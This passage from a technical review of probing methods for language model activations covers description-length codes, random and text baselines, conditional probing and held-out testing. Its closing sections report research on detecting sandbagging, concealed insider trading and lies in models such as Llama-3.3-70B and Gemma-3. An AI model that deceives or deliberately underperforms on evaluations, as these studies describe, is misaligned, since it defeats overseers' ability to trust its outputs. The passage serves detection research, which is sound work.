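Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Without a probe, the 950,028 training tags would take about 5.2 million bits to encode. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits.

| Activations | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Variational: real | Variational: control | Online: real | Online: control |
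|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 1.6 to 1.7 times as many bits to encode. On the first layer, they took more than five times as many. The extra bits went into describing a larger probe. Starting from the same design, the variational method kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for real tags on ELMo's first layer, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

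Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. The real tags have a shorter code on the first layer, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more selective on the second. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts accuracy on the control task, while the code length for the real tags includes no such correction. With the variational code, random tags take 385,000 more bits than real ones on the first layer and 509,000 more on the second, so comparing against the control favours the second layer here too. A short code for the real tags means that they are easy to learn from the activations, and the word's identity can contribute to that ease.

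For a second comparison, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the online code length in thousands of bits. The networks' columns show results for the first layer.

| Task | Word vectors | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3; 462 | 97.8; 192 | 95.7; 294 |
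| Phrase type | 75.9; 1,149 | 86.4; 570 | 77.6; 1,081 |
| Dependency label | 80.9; 175 | 94.0; 74 | 90.3; 106 |
| Semantic role | 81.1; 381 | 91.9; 212 | 84.4; 365 |
| Coreference | 89.9; 60 | 92.9; 51 | 90.7; 65 |

The trained network has a shorter code than the random network in every row, although a measure of total information would barely distinguish them. Description length does not clearly separate them better than accuracy does. On parts of speech, the random network's code is 1.5 times as long as the trained network's, but its error rate is almost twice as high (4.3 percent against 2.2). The ratio between the networks is larger for code length on phrase types, but larger for error rate on dependency labels and semantic roles.

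Voita and Titov also say that context improves compression, relative to the word vectors, at most half as much in the random network as in the trained one. Their variational results for parts of speech and dependency labels do not support this claim. For coreference in the second layer, the variational code is even slightly shorter for the random network (54,300 bits against 56,800), although the online code is shorter for the trained one.

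Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, question whether researchers need description length at all when datasets are large. By their count, looking up the training labels could solve 97 percent of the part-of-speech test items in the Penn Treebank. When they removed those items, an ordinary linear probe scored 83 percent on BERT and 25 percent on a randomly initialised copy. The copy's word vectors were also random, which made it an easier baseline to beat than Voita and Titov's random network.

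Ray Choudhury and Kalra add a theoretical objection. In a standard approximation, a model with p parameters trained on n examples takes about (p/2) log n bits to describe, regardless of what the activations contain, so the probe's description length could not distinguish one network from another. That approximation requires many more examples than parameters. It may suit a linear probe, but Voita and Titov's main probe has about two million parameters, roughly twice the number of training tags.

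### How stable the results are

Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones in eight of the ten, while the code for real tags was shorter in all ten. The random seed also affected accuracy more than code length. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48 percent for the first layer and 97.31 for the second, and with another it was 97.38 for the first and 97.48 for the second. The code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart across all five seeds.

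The online code for real tags on the word vectors barely changed with the probe design, ranging from 163,000 to 173,000 bits. The code for random tags was always longer, but its length varied much more, from 275,000 to 438,000 bits. All ten designs were small variations on one kind of network, trained in much the same way, so these results are little evidence of how a linear probe or a very different architecture would rank the layers.

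The choice of code can also matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses description length to test explanations of a model's answers, cites earlier evidence that variational codes are often much longer than necessary and that online codes come closer to the true minimum. Voita and Titov, however, found that the two codes mostly agreed on their data.

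Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that rankings can also reverse with the size of the dataset. In their example, the label is the parity of a hidden subset of d input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1). One representation gives the label itself, with a fraction of the labels flipped at random. The other gives the raw bits. Suppose d is 100 and one label in ten is flipped. With the noisy label, a probe needs about 0.47 bits to encode the true label of each example, however many examples there are. With the raw bits, a probe that can solve the parity equations exactly needs about 100 bits to identify the subset and nothing after that. The noisy label therefore gives the shorter description on 100 examples, at about 47 bits against 100, but the longer one on 1,000, at about 469 against 100. The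 raw bits would never help a probe that cannot solve such equations.

Whitney and colleagues propose that researchers first choose a target loss, then count only the bits above that level until the probe reaches it. This surplus description length no longer depends on dataset size, but it still depends on the probe and its training.

### What a short code can hide

Memorising lengthens the description because a probe needs more examples as the list of words grows. A short rule that the probe works out by itself adds much less. If a nonlinear probe needs 200 labels to learn the exclusive-or from the model that only copies its two bits, it can send 100,000 labels in roughly 200 bits, because the labels after the first 200 take almost none, even though the model never computed the exclusive-or. A linear probe would need all 100,000 bits, so the researcher's choice of probe family decides the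 result, as it does for accuracy.

The code length also excludes anything that Alice and Bob share at the start. With a randomly initialised probe, they share little more than a preference for some functions over others. If they started from a pretrained language model, nothing it had already learned would count towards the code length, and the code could be short because of information in the readout rather than in the target model.

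A surface confound usually gives a short description length too. Suppose half of a set of 1,000 statements are true, and a probe can guess which ones from their length with 95 percent accuracy. Once the probe has learned this, encoding the labels takes about 0.29 bits each, or 290 bits in total instead of 1,000. The code can be this short even if the target model doesn't represent truth at all. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) uses description length to measure how easily probes can extract two such surface cues, the presence of negation and word overlap between two sentences.

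Easily extracted features matter in their own right, because models often come to rely on them during fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found that how easily a feature can be extracted helps predict whether a fine-tuned model will use it. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when the prompt had a target feature and negative text when it did not, and added a second, irrelevant feature that tended to appear alongside the target. When the target was harder to extract relative to the irrelevant feature, a larger share of training prompts had to contain the irrelevant feature without the target before GPT-2 learned to disregard it. Across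 three tasks, that share rose from 1 percent to 5 percent to 50 percent.

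## Baselines from the input text and from untrained networks

If a probe for truth has learned length instead, a classifier that sees only the length of each statement will do about as well. A researcher can check for this by giving a readout a simple summary of the text and comparing its score with the probe's. They can also use the same probe on a network that never learned the task, such as one with random weights. Both comparisons help estimate how often a readout would score well if the model lacked the structure, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio in the first section.

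### Why random networks score well

Activations from a network with random weights can still be useful. In reservoir computing, an older approach to machine learning, researchers leave a recurrent network random and train only the readout, and such systems can recognise speech and predict time series. The two-bit example from the first section shows how a random layer can do part of a computation without any training. A linear probe can't compute the exclusive-or from a and b. But if the bits first pass through a layer of many random units, each computing max(0, ua + vb + c), the four inputs will almost certainly no longer lie in one plane, and a linear probe can then get all four right.

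Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared recurrent networks trained on language modelling, translation and other tasks with one that kept its random starting weights. Their probe, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted parts of speech and supertags, a finer set of 1,327 labels for how each word combines with its neighbours. When the probe was trained on all the labelled sentences, the random network scored only 3 points below the best trained network on parts of speech and 8 points below it on supertags. When the probe was trained on 1 percent of the sentences, the random network fell below every trained network and below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags with this smaller training set.

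Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the random network was identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from the activations, and probes on the random network did better than those on any trained network. The trained networks' advantage on tags therefore can't come from recording the neighbouring words better. Cutting the probe's training data revealed the memorising, as did Voita and Titov's online code two years later.

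Researchers also differ in how much of the network they randomise. An untrained sentence encoder in *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) did very well on linguistic probes, but its inputs were pretrained word vectors, and multiplying these by a random matrix at each step also recorded word order. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that pretrained word vectors contributed considerably to what probes recovered from models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A baseline should keep the trained vectors if the claim is about what the layers above them learned, and randomise them too if the claim is about training as a whole. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) ran both versions on two multilingual models. The random networks clearly beat guessing the most common label but were far worse than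 the trained ones. Perturbing the input changed the random networks' accuracy by less than a point, which suggests that the probes relied on the word itself and made little use of its context.

For some properties, a probe does so well on a random network that training the network can add little. One task in *Learning to Read Out* uses short stories in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the probe must identify the recipient. The prompts come in pairs that contain the same words in a different order, so a probe can't beat chance using only which words occur. A probe on an untrained version of the language model Pythia-6.9B still scored 0.928, because the random layers preserved enough of the word order.

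In another task, the model has to pick the smaller of two numbers. The probe's accuracy was 0.86 before the model was trained and 1.00 at the end, so only 14 percentage points can be credited to training. The trained model preferred the right number only 45 percent of the time. Without the starting score, these results would look like strong evidence that the model had learned to compare numbers but could not express the result.

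Sparse autoencoders need this control as well. Researchers often score an autoencoder's features by having one language model describe when a feature is active and another use the description to predict its activity on new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores did not separate trained networks from networks with random weights. One likely reason is that text is already sparse. A passage contains only a few of the words in the vocabulary, and random layers preserve a good deal of information about which ones. A feature that is active on a single word is easy to describe and predict, so it can score well even if the network has learned nothing. A high score shows that the description fits the feature, but researchers need other evidence that training produced the feature.

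### A trained model that was not involved

When the label describes a model's own behaviour, another trained model is a more demanding comparison than a random one. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 prompts that conflict mildly with the values developers usually train into models, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification on 42 and gave a substantive answer to the other 58. A linear probe on the activations just before the response predicted which of the two the model would do. Its balanced accuracy was 0.866, where chance is 0.5, and was higher than in all 200 runs with shuffled labels.

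Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had written none of the responses, and the probe scored 0.72. A probe could therefore get about 22 of the 37 points above chance without using the model whose behaviour it was predicting. Ambiguous prompts tend to lead to requests for clarification, and a probe can detect ambiguity in either model's activations. The permutation test could not reveal this, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with ambiguity.

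The remaining 14 points, or roughly 14 of the 100 prompts, may reflect how the larger model decides. Jalal-Kamali notes that they may also come from the larger model representing the same prompt in more detail. A model of similar ability that responds differently would have been a closer match. Jalal-Kamali also changed the activations directly, which gives better evidence about whether the model uses the information.

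### Adding to a baseline instead of subtracting it

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's, the usual method, can hide what a model contributes. Suppose the word alone determines the part of speech for 90 percent of the words in a text and leaves two equally likely options for the rest. A probe given only the word is right 95 percent of the time. Now suppose a layer resolves all the ambiguous cases but keeps no information about the easy ones, so a probe on it guesses only 20 percent of those correctly. Its score is 10 + 18 = 28 percent. Subtraction gives −67 points, although the layer contains all the information about part of speech that the word alone lacks.

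Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the baseline to both probes instead. With B for the baseline, R for the activations and [B; R] for the two lists joined together, the two measures are:

baselined score = Perf(R) − Perf(B)

conditional score = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros replace the missing activations so that both probes have the same size. In the invented example, the conditional score is 100 − 95 = 5 points, the largest possible gain over using the word alone. If performance is measured with cross-entropy, the conditional score estimates a conditional form of V-information.

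Hewitt and colleagues used this method to compare ELMo's layers again. With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about the part of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's apparent deficit was therefore information that the word vectors already supplied. This partly confirms Hewitt and Liang's suspicion, but the first layer stayed slightly ahead. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers, part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. Conditioning did not change the results for names and sentiment.

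The method also helps with the negative gains that Pimentel and colleagues estimated for Turkish. Hewitt and colleagues point out that although the gain is defined conditionally, it is estimated by training one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtracting their scores. A probe given both can ignore the activations if they don't help, so only fitting errors can make it score worse than the baseline probe.

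### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A difference between two scores still doesn't show how large it could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between two reference points. Let T be the property, O a declared set of simple inputs and I everything the model received. For a numerical property, the reference points are:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

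These are the best R² that any predictor could reach from O and from I. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Comparing R² values without their floors and ceilings can therefore mislead. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for how precisely a gene's measurements determine its activity. R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The number of molecules sequenced per cell gave a floor of 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. Both ceilings were 0.97, so U was 0.57 on the first and 0.52 on the second.

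Headroom can disappear because the simple inputs predict the property by themselves, which raises the floor, or because the full input stops revealing it, which lowers the ceiling. Garg shows why the ceiling matters using small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. To weight the studies well, a transformer must estimate how much their true effects differ. When Garg switched to data in which measurement noise hid these differences, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, as if the representation had gotten much worse. But the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so U rose from 0.78 to 0.82. In a version with linear probes, a conditional score without a ceiling dropped from 0.58 to 0.31, which would have suggested that the representation had gotten worse.

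### Published probes against a text floor

Garg also computed floors for several well-known probes of language models, using classifiers that took no input from the models. The table gives R² for places and accuracy for everything else. The results for places are from the largest model, Llama-2-70B.

| Property | Inputs allowed for the floor | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, black or white, linear probe | Who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
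| Othello, black or white, nonlinear probe | Same | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello, own or opponent's, linear probe | Same | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| World places, coordinates | Letter sequences in the name | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places, coordinates | Same | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places, coordinates | Same | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| User's age | Words and letter sequences in the conversation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
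| User's gender | Same | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

In Othello, placing a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another disc of the same colour. Garg's floor leaves out these flips, so every disc keeps its first colour. It still gets 80 percent of squares right, which is more than the linear probe for absolute colour. The linear probe for relative colour (own or opponent's) scored far above its floor, so the activations must encode the effect of the flips in a form that a linear probe can use.

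Activations that score below the floor may still add information, since they might have lost easy information and gained something else. Garg checked this with conditional probing, adding the activations to a linear probe on disc placement. The probe's accuracy stayed at 77 percent for absolute colour but rose from 81 to 99 percent for relative colour.

The floor depends on which inputs the researcher declares. The floor for absolute colour was 0.62 when the inputs were only the move number and the square's position, and adding facts about the last few moves raised it to 0.66. The same linear probe recovered 33 percent of the headroom above the 0.62 floor and 24 percent of the headroom above the 0.66 floor, but it scored below the floor that includes disc placement. A summary that approximated the flips would give an even higher floor. Garg recommends choosing the inputs before looking at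 any probe scores, and reporting several nested sets of inputs when no choice is obviously right.

The spelling of a place name alone gives a good deal of information about its location. The probes for the world and the United States still did much better than the floor. In New York City, where many names contain a borough or a number, the 70B model's score of 0.36 was within the floor's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the 7B model's score of 0.22 was below it. Neither score is good evidence of an internal map of the city. The larger model may have scored higher only because it makes better use of the cues in the names.

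The ceilings for the language-model probes are less certain than those in Garg's controlled experiments. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the other properties, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A better text classifier would raise the floors, so they may also be too low, which would make U too high. When the headroom is only 2 points, as it is for age, small errors in either direction change U a lot, so Garg compares those scores with the floor directly.

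The formal definition of the floor also fits these cases poorly. The letter sequences in a name almost determine which place it is, so the best possible predictor could give the place's coordinates from them, and the floor would be close to 1. As Garg acknowledges, the estimated floor is what a classifier can learn from those sequences using the probe's own training examples. The comparison therefore measures usable information, like V-information, but is also limited by the amount of training data. This suits the claim about places, because Llama-2 learned where places are in its earlier training, and the score above the floor measures how much of that knowledge the probe can extract.

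### Removing format from the activations

Researchers can also try to remove surface features from the activations before probing them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, which tested whether a model reasons differently about different kinds of problem. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks, representing deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation). A linear probe on one layer identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent cross-validated accuracy. They then used a regression to predict the activations from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, and probed what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3. They conclude that task format accounts for the entire separation.

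Accuracy would almost certainly have fallen to chance even if Qwen3 reasoned in three distinct ways. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so the source and the label are the same variable. Regressing out the source subtracts each benchmark's average activations from its own tasks. The three groups then have nearly the same average, so a linear probe has almost nothing to separate them by.

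Part of the same loss occurs whenever a confound correlates with the property. If the correlation is r, and a linear regression removes the confound from the activations, a linear probe can explain at most 1 − r² of the variation in the property, even if the model represents it perfectly. That leaves 75 percent when r is 0.5, 19 percent when r is 0.9 and nothing when r is 1. Removing response length is also risky because Qwen3 wrote the responses, so if it did reason differently about different tasks, their length could be one of the effects.

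The study does show that the original 100 percent accuracy is no evidence for separate modes of reasoning. A probe for the source benchmark also scored 100 percent, and either label determines the other. The probe's accuracy was nearly perfect even between the two benchmarks with four answer options, so differences in vocabulary or subject may be enough to tell them apart. Conditional probing would not help, because once the baseline includes the source, no uncertainty about the reasoning label remains. Separating reasoning type from format would require data that include each type of reasoning in several formats and each format with several types of reasoning.

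### A larger text baseline can be a weaker one

Removing too much makes a probe look worse than it is, while a poorly fitted text baseline makes it look better. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, encountered this problem with probes for benchmark contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training data. Such a probe learns to separate suspect questions from questions the model cannot have seen. If the two sets come from different years, the probe may learn only their differences in topic and style. Braun cites earlier work in which classifiers with no access to the model did well on several popular datasets for this reason.

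Braun therefore requires a two-part control. The researcher reruns the procedure with random labels, which can expose mistakes such as test data leaking into the probe's training. Random labels alone would not catch a difference in style between the two sets, so the researcher also builds the strongest classifier they can from surface differences, using averaged word vectors, character sequences, length, punctuation, and the probabilities an unrelated language model gives to the text.

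Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's failed as a test for contamination in Braun's simulations. The data had no contamination, and the test was designed to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. It did so 3 percent of the time with 96 surface features as controls, but 99 percent of the time with 1,200. The larger classifier had more features to fit with the same number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 65 percent to 57, and the probe's advantage seemed to grow. Garg's floors could have the same error, although Garg reduces the risk by trying linear and nonlinear classifiers and keeping the one that does best on separate validation data.

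Braun compared the probe's accuracy across layers, using weights that sum to zero so that the surface score cancels out. Surface differences can be easier to detect in some layers than in others, so this comparison needs its own baseline, which Braun estimated by splitting the uncontaminated questions into two groups that differ on the surface. On real models, that estimate varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the distribution Braun was testing against. Allowing for this raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The test did not detect contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

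### What the comparisons leave open

A probe can beat a text baseline even if the model hasn't computed the property. For example, a linear probe on the two-bit model that stores a, b and their product beats the same probe on the two bits alone, but the probe still has to combine the stored numbers itself. A probe on a trained network can also beat one on a random network because of a confound such as topic or style, which training can make easier to detect.

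A tie between a probe and its baseline is just as hard to interpret. A 2024 study of Llama-2-Chat presented its probes for user attributes as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user. The probes' accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 were all within the confidence intervals of Garg's word-based baselines. But language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given age, gender, education or social status, and the text was meant to reflect that attribute. A probe for age would therefore score about 0.98 whether the model kept track of the user's age or only preserved the words. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish an internal picture of the user nor rule it out. When Garg trained the baseline on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes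 with data from both, so part of the cue was the style of the model that wrote the text. To find out whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users, researchers would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

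## Testing on held-out groups

A text baseline covers only the cues that a researcher thinks to include. To test for cues that nobody has listed, a researcher can hold out a whole group of data, such as a dataset, topic, sentence template or author. They train the probe on the other groups and score it on the held-out one, where cues that appear only in the training groups can't help it.

Unlike a split that holds out whole groups, a random split puts examples from every group in both the training and test data, so anything that correlates with the label in training also correlates with it in the test. A good score then rules out a probe that memorised individual examples, but not one that learned a confound.

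### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has four equally large datasets of statements, A to D, and half the statements in each are true. The rule "longer statements are true" is right for 95 percent of statements in A and B, 50 percent in C and 20 percent in D. One probe can recover only a statement's length and its dataset. It learns the best length rule for each training dataset, and on a new dataset it applies the rule that works best across the training datasets combined. A second probe recovers a real truth signal that is right for 80 percent of statements in every dataset.

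| Dataset tested | Length probe, random split | Length probe, dataset held out | Truth probe, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 80 |
| B | 95 | 95 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Average | 80 | 65 | 80 |

Average scores on a random split don't distinguish the two probes. Averages from leaving out one dataset at a time do, but the whole drop comes from dataset D, where the cue is reversed. Holding out A changes nothing because B has the same cue, and the length probe still beats the truth probe on both. Researchers should therefore report the score for each held-out dataset as well as the average.

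Real drops can be larger. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on numerical summaries of text to detect sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance. The classifiers detected 89 percent of cases when the data mixed text from several models, but 2 percent under controls that kept the model the same. They had learned to identify which model wrote the text, and could separate one model's honest answers from another's.

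### Truth probes and the word "not"

In an early test of truth probes, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on five of six datasets, each covering a subject such as animals, cities or companies, and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this on LLaMA 30B, an open language model, and added a seventh dataset, about capitals. Their probes classified 81 to 83 percent of the held-out scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. They scored about 97 percent on capitals, but that dataset overlapped substantially with the one on cities, so the probes had already trained on some of its content.

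Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the scientific facts, giving statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by "not" would score about 18 percent, because it would misclassify every negated statement whose original it had classified correctly. The negation therefore changed some of the probes' classifications, but far too few.

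Training new probes on all the original datasets, including the scientific facts themselves, and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 percent. The earlier tests, which left out one subject at a time, had not revealed the problem because few statements in any of the datasets contained a negation, so a probe for "true and contains no negation" would have passed them all.

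*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used datasets that differed in sentence form as well as topic. The datasets covered city locations, translations of Spanish words, number comparisons, and negated versions of some of these. In Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95 percent of the translations correctly.

Those probes had trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. They suggested that including opposites stops a probe from relying on how closely two words are associated, which a model may represent. "Beijing" and "China" are just as closely associated in the true statement "Beijing is in China" as in the false statement "Beijing is not in China".

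They also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on translations, where true statements tend to be probable, but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. The truth probes therefore used something beyond how plausible the text was.

### A text classifier on the same transfers

In October 2026, Garg checked whether the wording of the statements could explain these results. A classifier using only words and letter sequences scored 0.99 on "larger than" statements and 0.97 on "smaller than" ones, so wording could nearly explain the results within these two number datasets. Testing on a random split of them therefore reveals almost nothing about the model. Garg then trained text classifiers on some datasets and tested them on others, as Marks and Tegmark had done with probes.

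| Trained on | Tested on | Text classifier | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Where the probes reached 0.96 or more, the text classifier was at chance. This is good evidence that the probes' transfer was not due to wording. It is weaker evidence that they found truth, because a text classifier trained on number comparisons has no way to learn Spanish. A probe that tracked only the association between a Spanish word and its English meaning would also have beaten the classifier on translations. The result for negated translations is more convincing, since association usually gives the wrong answer there.

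The text classifier sometimes scores below chance because cues it learned in training indicate the opposite label in the held-out group. The negated cities dataset repeats every pair in the cities dataset with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs gets them wrong. Similarly, the rule that identifies true "larger than" statements gives the wrong label for every "smaller than" statement.

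### Grammar and requests for tools

Testing on more groups shows more fully where a probe works. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used 40 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, each dataset covering a particular construction. For each of 25 models, they fitted a probe on each dataset and tested it on all 40, giving a 40-by-40 matrix of scores. Each probe was the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

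Li and Kim counted a probe as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 points. At the end of the sentence, the share of successful combinations ranged from 8 percent in the smallest model to 94 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out pairs of datasets about the same grammatical phenomenon lowered this share by only 2.2 points on average, but accuracy was still 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena. The threshold is also low, since a probe could pass with about 55 percent accuracy.

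Li and Kim ran several checks for confounds. At the word just before a sentence became ungrammatical, where the two classes should not yet differ, the probes detected nothing beyond noise. Accuracy stayed well above the shuffled-label results after they used a regression to remove the effects of sentence length, shared words and similar activations. They also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which reverses the usual correlation between grammaticality and probability, and accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

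A probe that transfers to everything may be detecting something broader than grammar. Li and Kim therefore also tested their probes on properties such as plausibility and factual truth. The probes succeeded on 11 percent of the combinations involving these properties, compared with 56 percent for grammar. Li and Kim concluded that the probes mostly capture grammaticality, with some general acceptability mixed in.

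Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, probed for whether a user's request requires outside information, processing such as arithmetic, or a change to the world such as a booking. These three yes-or-no labels give eight classes. Much of their data came in families of eight requests about the same scenario, one per class. They kept each family on one side of the train-test split, so neither the topic nor a memorised scenario could reveal the class. Of the 920 test requests, 400 came from five subject areas they had kept out of this part of the training data.

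They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, but the request states the number it asks for. The table gives the percentage of requests with all three labels right, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Readout | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 94.02 | 60.45 |
| Bag of words | 83.26 | 38.64 |
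| Sentence embeddings from another model | 84.13 | 37.27 |

The probe's lead over the bag of words doubled from 11 points to 22, so the probe used something that the bag of words lacked. But the probe's accuracy fell by 34 points. Words such as "current" can indicate the same label in every subject area, so testing on new subject areas alone did not reveal the probe's reliance on them. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out every stylistic shortcut.

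### Quirky models

In most truth datasets, the model usually answers correctly, so a probe could succeed by predicting the model's answer rather than the truth. To separate the two, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Mallen and colleagues made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

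The hardest test is to train a probe on Alice's easy questions and apply it to Bob's hard ones. This mimics a situation in which people can check only easy answers but want to know when a model is wrong about hard ones. "The correct answer" and "what the model will say" differ in Bob's prompts but are the same in Alice's, so the training labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. They calculated how much of the gap between a low and a high reference point each probe recovered, much as Garg does with headroom. The low point comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the high point from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap when transferred from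 Alice's prompts to Bob's, and 75 percent when the questions also became harder. On the hard questions the two reference points averaged 0.53 and 0.87, so 75 percent corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. Results varied by dataset, and on one set of science questions the same method recovered only 40 percent.

These results are good evidence that the models still represented the correct answer in a form that did not depend on the name. But Mallen and colleagues changed only a small part of each model's computation, so the correct answer may have been easier to find than in a model trained for a long time to give false ones.

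### Deception probes

Deception adds a difficulty, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on two new situations, concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. Those transcripts also differ in topic, so this comparison is more open to confounds than one between deceptive and honest responses to the same situation.

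Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers from open models, covers more kinds of lie. Its main finding, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) summarise it in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, is that existing detectors systematically fail on some kinds, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. In their own experiments with this data, Goyal and colleagues varied how many layers a probe could use and how many parameters it had. On kinds of lie absent from training, more layers did not always help, but more parameters did. Restricting a probe's capacity therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer.

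Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to report whether they had lied. They collected lies in 12 settings, trained Gemma-3 models on half the types and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training. Combining more datasets did not help.

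Surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the category of lie did. Detectors trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters transferred well to models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to lies in role-play. The labels may explain some of this failure. A model playing a press officer may not be lying in the same sense, and a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of all the labels.

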